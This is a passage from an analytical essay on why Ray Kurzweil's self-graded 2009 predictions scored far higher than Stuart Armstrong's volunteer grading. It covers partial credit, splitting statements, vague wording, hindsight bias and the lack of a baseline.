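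A few dissenters can keep a statement's average from rounding to "true". For a statement about cochlear implants, the most common grade was "true", but many volunteers chose "weakly false" or "false", and the average was about 2.5, halfway between "weakly true" and "cannot decide". Averaging also makes Kurzweil's failures look less severe. More than half of the individual grades were "false", but only 32 of the 105 statements had an average that rounded to "false". Averaging pulls disputed statements away from both extremes, so quoting the three successes without the 32 failures is misleading.

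The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. One was that a fully convincing virtual sense of touch would be widely available, which would still have been false after another two years. The statement with the best average grade was that the human underclass continues to be an issue.

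## Why do the grades differ so much?

Kurzweil and the volunteers graded the same chapter, but their scores differed by more than 40 points. They differed in how they treated half-right predictions, divided the text and interpreted its vague words. Kurzweil was also grading himself. The extra time he allowed for late predictions explains very little of the gap.

### Partial credit and late predictions

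Kurzweil's 86 percent includes his top two grades, while the volunteers' 27 percent includes only their top grade, "true", so comparing the two figures is unfair. A fair comparison would use either the top grade alone (the strict share) or the top two grades (the lenient share) for both.

| What counts as a success | Kurzweil | Volunteers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top grade only (strict share) | 78% | 27% | 51 points |
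| Top two grades (lenient share) | 86% | 43% | 43 points |
| Top two grades, leaving out "cannot decide" | 86% | 48% | 38 points |

Kurzweil's score is higher than the volunteers' whichever grades count as correct. The gap is 24 points even when his score includes only the predictions he gave his top grade (78 percent) and theirs includes everything they did not mark false or weakly false (54 percent).

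Kurzweil's percentages are shares of predictions, while the volunteers' are shares of grades. The second-best grades also differ in meaning. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that were late, but a volunteer could choose "weakly true" for one that was on time and only partly right. Kurzweil called such predictions "partially correct" and left them out of his lenient share. Including them would raise that share from 86 to 98 percent and widen the gap.

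Partial credit can make much less difference than this. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among those it made from 2018 to 2024. Its score is 53 percent without partial credit and 59 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

Late predictions explain little of the difference, because both sides accepted those that came true by the end of 2011. The volunteers graded in late 2012 and could look up what had happened, whereas Kurzweil had to guess which of his late predictions were about to come true. But even if all his guesses were wrong, his score would fall by only eight points.

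### Splitting

How a grader divides the text can matter far more. One LessWrong reader graded the same ten paragraphs as Armstrong and scored Kurzweil at 10 to 20 percent, while Armstrong had found half the paragraphs at least weakly true. The reader thought the scores differed mainly because Armstrong accepted a paragraph if most of it was right, while the reader required every part to be basically right. For example, the reader agreed with Kurzweil that people were still concerned about an underclass, but marked the whole paragraph false because of the two sentences that followed. The reader expected Kurzweil to score higher if each sentence were graded separately. Another reader defended the strict rule, arguing that a detailed picture of the future is strong evidence for Kurzweil's theory only if all of it is right.

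Splitting a passage into separate predictions can raise Kurzweil's score. He wrote, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and then, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." The first sentence was false and the second was true. A grader who counts them separately gives Kurzweil one success out of two, while a grader who counts them as one prediction gives him zero out of one.

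The readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued over which was right. One defended the split by arguing that "A, though B" makes two separate claims, either of which can be true without the other, whereas in "A, because B" the first claim depends on the second. Another replied that the sentence about local roads only clarifies the one before it, since anyone who read that intelligent roads were mainly for long-distance travel would already assume that local roads were conventional. A third pointed out that the first claim is much more ambitious than the second, and would have treated the pair as a single prediction worth two points, with some credit for the part that came true.

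The second reader has the better case here, because Kurzweil gets a point for predicting that something would stay the same. But the sentence about local roads would have been false if intelligent roads had spread to every street by 2009, and critics would have held it against him. The volunteer who raised the example wondered whether it would still have seemed trivial in that case.

Rennie noticed the same pattern in the book's opening sentences about 2009. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that nobody would have disagreed if Kurzweil had stopped after saying that personal computers came in many sizes and shapes. But Kurzweil added that they were commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry. A grader who splits the sentence would count the first half as a clear success, while Rennie saw a correct statement "wedded" to a doubtful one.

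Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower the score. If the first of four statements is false and the other three depend on it, a grader who grades them separately counts four failures where Kurzweil might count one.

Differences in how critics split the predictions into separate statements explain much of the disagreement among those who graded the same ten paragraphs. They probably explain much less of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers, because both graded finely divided lists. Armstrong's list, which the volunteers used, had 172 statements to Kurzweil's 147, so it should have received more credit for easy predictions.

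### Vague words

One of the sharper disputes was over Kurzweil's prediction that most text would be created by dictation. Anissimov listed it as a failure in January 2010. Kurzweil replied to Knapp's criticism of the prediction in 2012, saying he had rated it partially correct. In the extract reprinted by 33rd Square, he doesn't mention that he had marked his second entry for the same prediction as wrong.

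Armstrong marked the prediction false in his first test, although he couldn't find good figures on how people produced text and relied partly on never having seen anyone dictate a document of any length. He had better evidence on the second half, that dictation software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found that it was nowhere near that good. Econlib (2010), an economics website, had quoted the writer Robert Fortner's view that accuracy stopped improving in 2001, before it reached human levels. According to *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, software has since made fewer errors than professional transcribers on two of the most common tests. On those tests, at least, the second half came true, but too late for Kurzweil's grace period or Armstrong's.

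None of the four graders counted the prediction as a success. Kurzweil and Knapp disagreed about how to label the miss. The gap between the headline scores must come from predictions that Kurzweil marked correct and the volunteers did not. Many of the chapter's predictions depend on words such as "common", "routinely" and "many".

Kurzweil wants readers to take such words broadly and in the sense they had when he wrote. He has a point about "computer". A commenter on *Disappointment in the Future* observed in 2008 that people did not think of their phones as computers, even though a reasonably priced phone could be more powerful than the commenter's 1999 desktop. Words of quantity are harder to defend this way. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* would call something "common" if seeing it was no surprise, and "typical" if its absence was surprising. The reader suspected that Kurzweil used "typical"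 for things that were merely common in this sense, and "common" for anything on sale, however rare or expensive.

Armstrong's rule was that ambiguity cannot make a false statement true. He argued that a published prediction is a form of communication, so if Kurzweil meant something other than what he wrote, the fault is Kurzweil's. For example, Kurzweil predicted that "virtual experience software" would be a very popular form of entertainment. This could mean virtual reality, which had not arrived, or just the better video games that had. Armstrong reasoned that Kurzweil would have said so if he had only meant better games, and marked the paragraph weakly false.

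When Armstrong later read Kurzweil's own grades, he found that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favor. Armstrong thought Kurzweil might have been twisting his predictions, might have been misled by hindsight, or might really have meant something different from what he wrote, but saw no way to tell which. Armstrong's rule is better for deciding whether to rely on a forecast, because readers in 1999 had only the words on the page. But it is harsh on a statement that has two reasonable meanings and came true in one of them.

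Aaron Saenz, who reviewed Kurzweil's report for the website Singularity Hub, thought that most of the predictions could be argued either way. One example he gave was the prediction that many children would learn to read on their own, on personal computers, before they started grade school. Kurzweil graded it correct, though he conceded that it might not be true of "most" children. He cited research showing that 9 percent of four-year-olds can read books by themselves before kindergarten, and a 2005 study of early readers that often mentioned computers as an influence. Nine percent of American four-year-olds is several hundred thousand children, which is "many" in one sense. But the figure does not show how many of them learned on a computer, or without a parent's help.

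Some of Kurzweil's grades are generous even by his own reading of the predictions. He predicted that computers would routinely include video cameras and reliably recognize their owners' faces. He graded this correct, although he wrote that face recognition systems were available "even if not widely used yet".

Kurzweil was also generous in grading as correct his prediction that spare computers on the internet would form virtual supercomputers. Armstrong and his coauthors listed it among the failures. His best example is Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins fold. It was running at 3.874 petaflops, less than a fifth of the 20 Kurzweil had predicted. He also cites an estimate that Google had 20 to 100 petaflops, but that came from Google's own servers, not spare capacity on other people's machines.

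Some of the disagreement may also come from graders who did not know what was already on sale. The reader who scored Armstrong's ten paragraphs at 10 to 20 percent was about to mark the prediction about walking machines for paraplegic people false, until they saw a news story that Armstrong had linked to. The same person was inclined to mark the prediction about reading machines for blind people false because they knew of no cheap handheld device that could read signs and displays, but Kurzweil's company already sold its phone-based reading device. The volunteers may well have made similar mistakes. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested showing them Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many changed their grades, which would have separated gaps in their knowledge from disagreements about words. Without that test or the volunteers' reasons, nobody can say how many of the 43 points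 come from each.

### Easy predictions and the missing baseline

Easy predictions raised both scores, so they do not explain the gap. They do bear on whether even the volunteers' 43 percent is impressive. Rennie complained that Kurzweil's clearest successes often "lack originality or profundity", and Saenz also thought many of them had been obvious.

Rennie's main example comes from Kurzweil's 1990 book, which won Kurzweil praise for foreseeing the public internet. Rennie wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the French government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, which they used to buy train tickets, look up phone numbers and exchange messages. By 1987 France had almost three million terminals. Armstrong has said that pointing out that others had an idea first is worthless unless one can show how mainstream and believable they were. Rennie's example meets that standard,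 but it concerns a different book, and he offers no such evidence for the predictions about 2009.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once it has happened, makes it hard to judge complaints that a prediction was too obvious. One volunteer thought that several true statements had been very obvious, including "China has also emerged as a powerful economic player", but wondered whether this was only hindsight. The volunteer's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* started a long argument.

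One reader insisted that China's rise had been easy to predict. In 1999 China was already the world's seventh-largest economy and the fastest-growing of the seven. Another reader answered that corruption, unrest or a political crisis could have stopped its growth, and that people had been just as confident about Japan shortly before its economy stagnated. If such forecasts were so easy, this reader said, the first should bet a thousand dollars on China's growth over the next decade. The first reader expected China to become the world's largest economy but would not bet on an exact growth rate, and in return challenged the second to forecast China's 2009 economy from the data available in 1999.

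The second reader refused, because nobody in 2013 could forget what had happened since 1999, and it would be hard to recover what people knew then. Many web pages had disappeared, and forecasters who had been wrong about China would not draw attention to their old articles. This is a good reason not to trust anyone's feeling that a prediction was obvious. It is a weaker defense of this prediction, because Kurzweil gave no growth rate, and China, already seventh in the world, would have had to do very badly to prove him wrong.

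Armstrong also defended Kurzweil by arguing that a specific claim usually has many more ways to be false than to be true, so 50 percent is a much better score than it would be for coin tosses. One of his examples was the prediction that computer security would be the main focus of the US Department of Defense. The State of AI Report makes the same point about its own forecasts, and adds that predicting "nothing unusual happens" would score well but be uninformative. But a specific claim is not always difficult to get right. When one reader suggested measuring how complex each prediction was, another gave the example "it will rain in Oxford at some point this year", which takes a lot of information to specify but is an easy prediction.

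The successes are also not all separate pieces of evidence. One commenter imagined a forecaster who makes a thousand predictions about computer performance, one for each consecutive minute. Almost all of them would come true or fail together, so a score of 1,000 out of 1,000 would show little more than a single success. Kurzweil's predictions are less closely linked. For example, supercomputers kept getting faster after the speed of individual processors had stopped keeping pace. But lighter portable computers, built-in cameras and wireless connections all benefited from the same progress in small electronics, and many of his failures stemmed from speech recognition.

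None of the counts has a baseline, the score that someone else would have got on the same predictions. In 2008, a commenter on *Disappointment in the Future* asked for a rival forecast of the same items, along with Kurzweil's probabilities. In 2013, another reader proposed that Kurzweil make new predictions for 2023 and that non-experts record which ones they agreed with. A third remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school when it came out and marking which predictions seemed right, and thought the copy might still be at home. Those marks would allow a comparison between one ordinary reader's judgment and Kurzweil's, without hindsight. Other readers pointed out that this would still understate his achievement, because it is easier to agree with a prediction than to think of it.

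### Two later verdicts

In 2022, Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu was far harsher the same year. He used the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited, as it stood when Diamandis's article appeared, and on a strict reading found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent. The list covers many target years and several of Kurzweil's books, so this figure doesn't grade the 2009 predictions alone and isn't comparable to the volunteers' 43 percent.

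Luu also graded other people, which gives a rough comparison. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, so Kurzweil's result was ordinary among the professional futurists Luu could score. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent, though Luu picked Yegge because he remembered him as a good forecaster. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.
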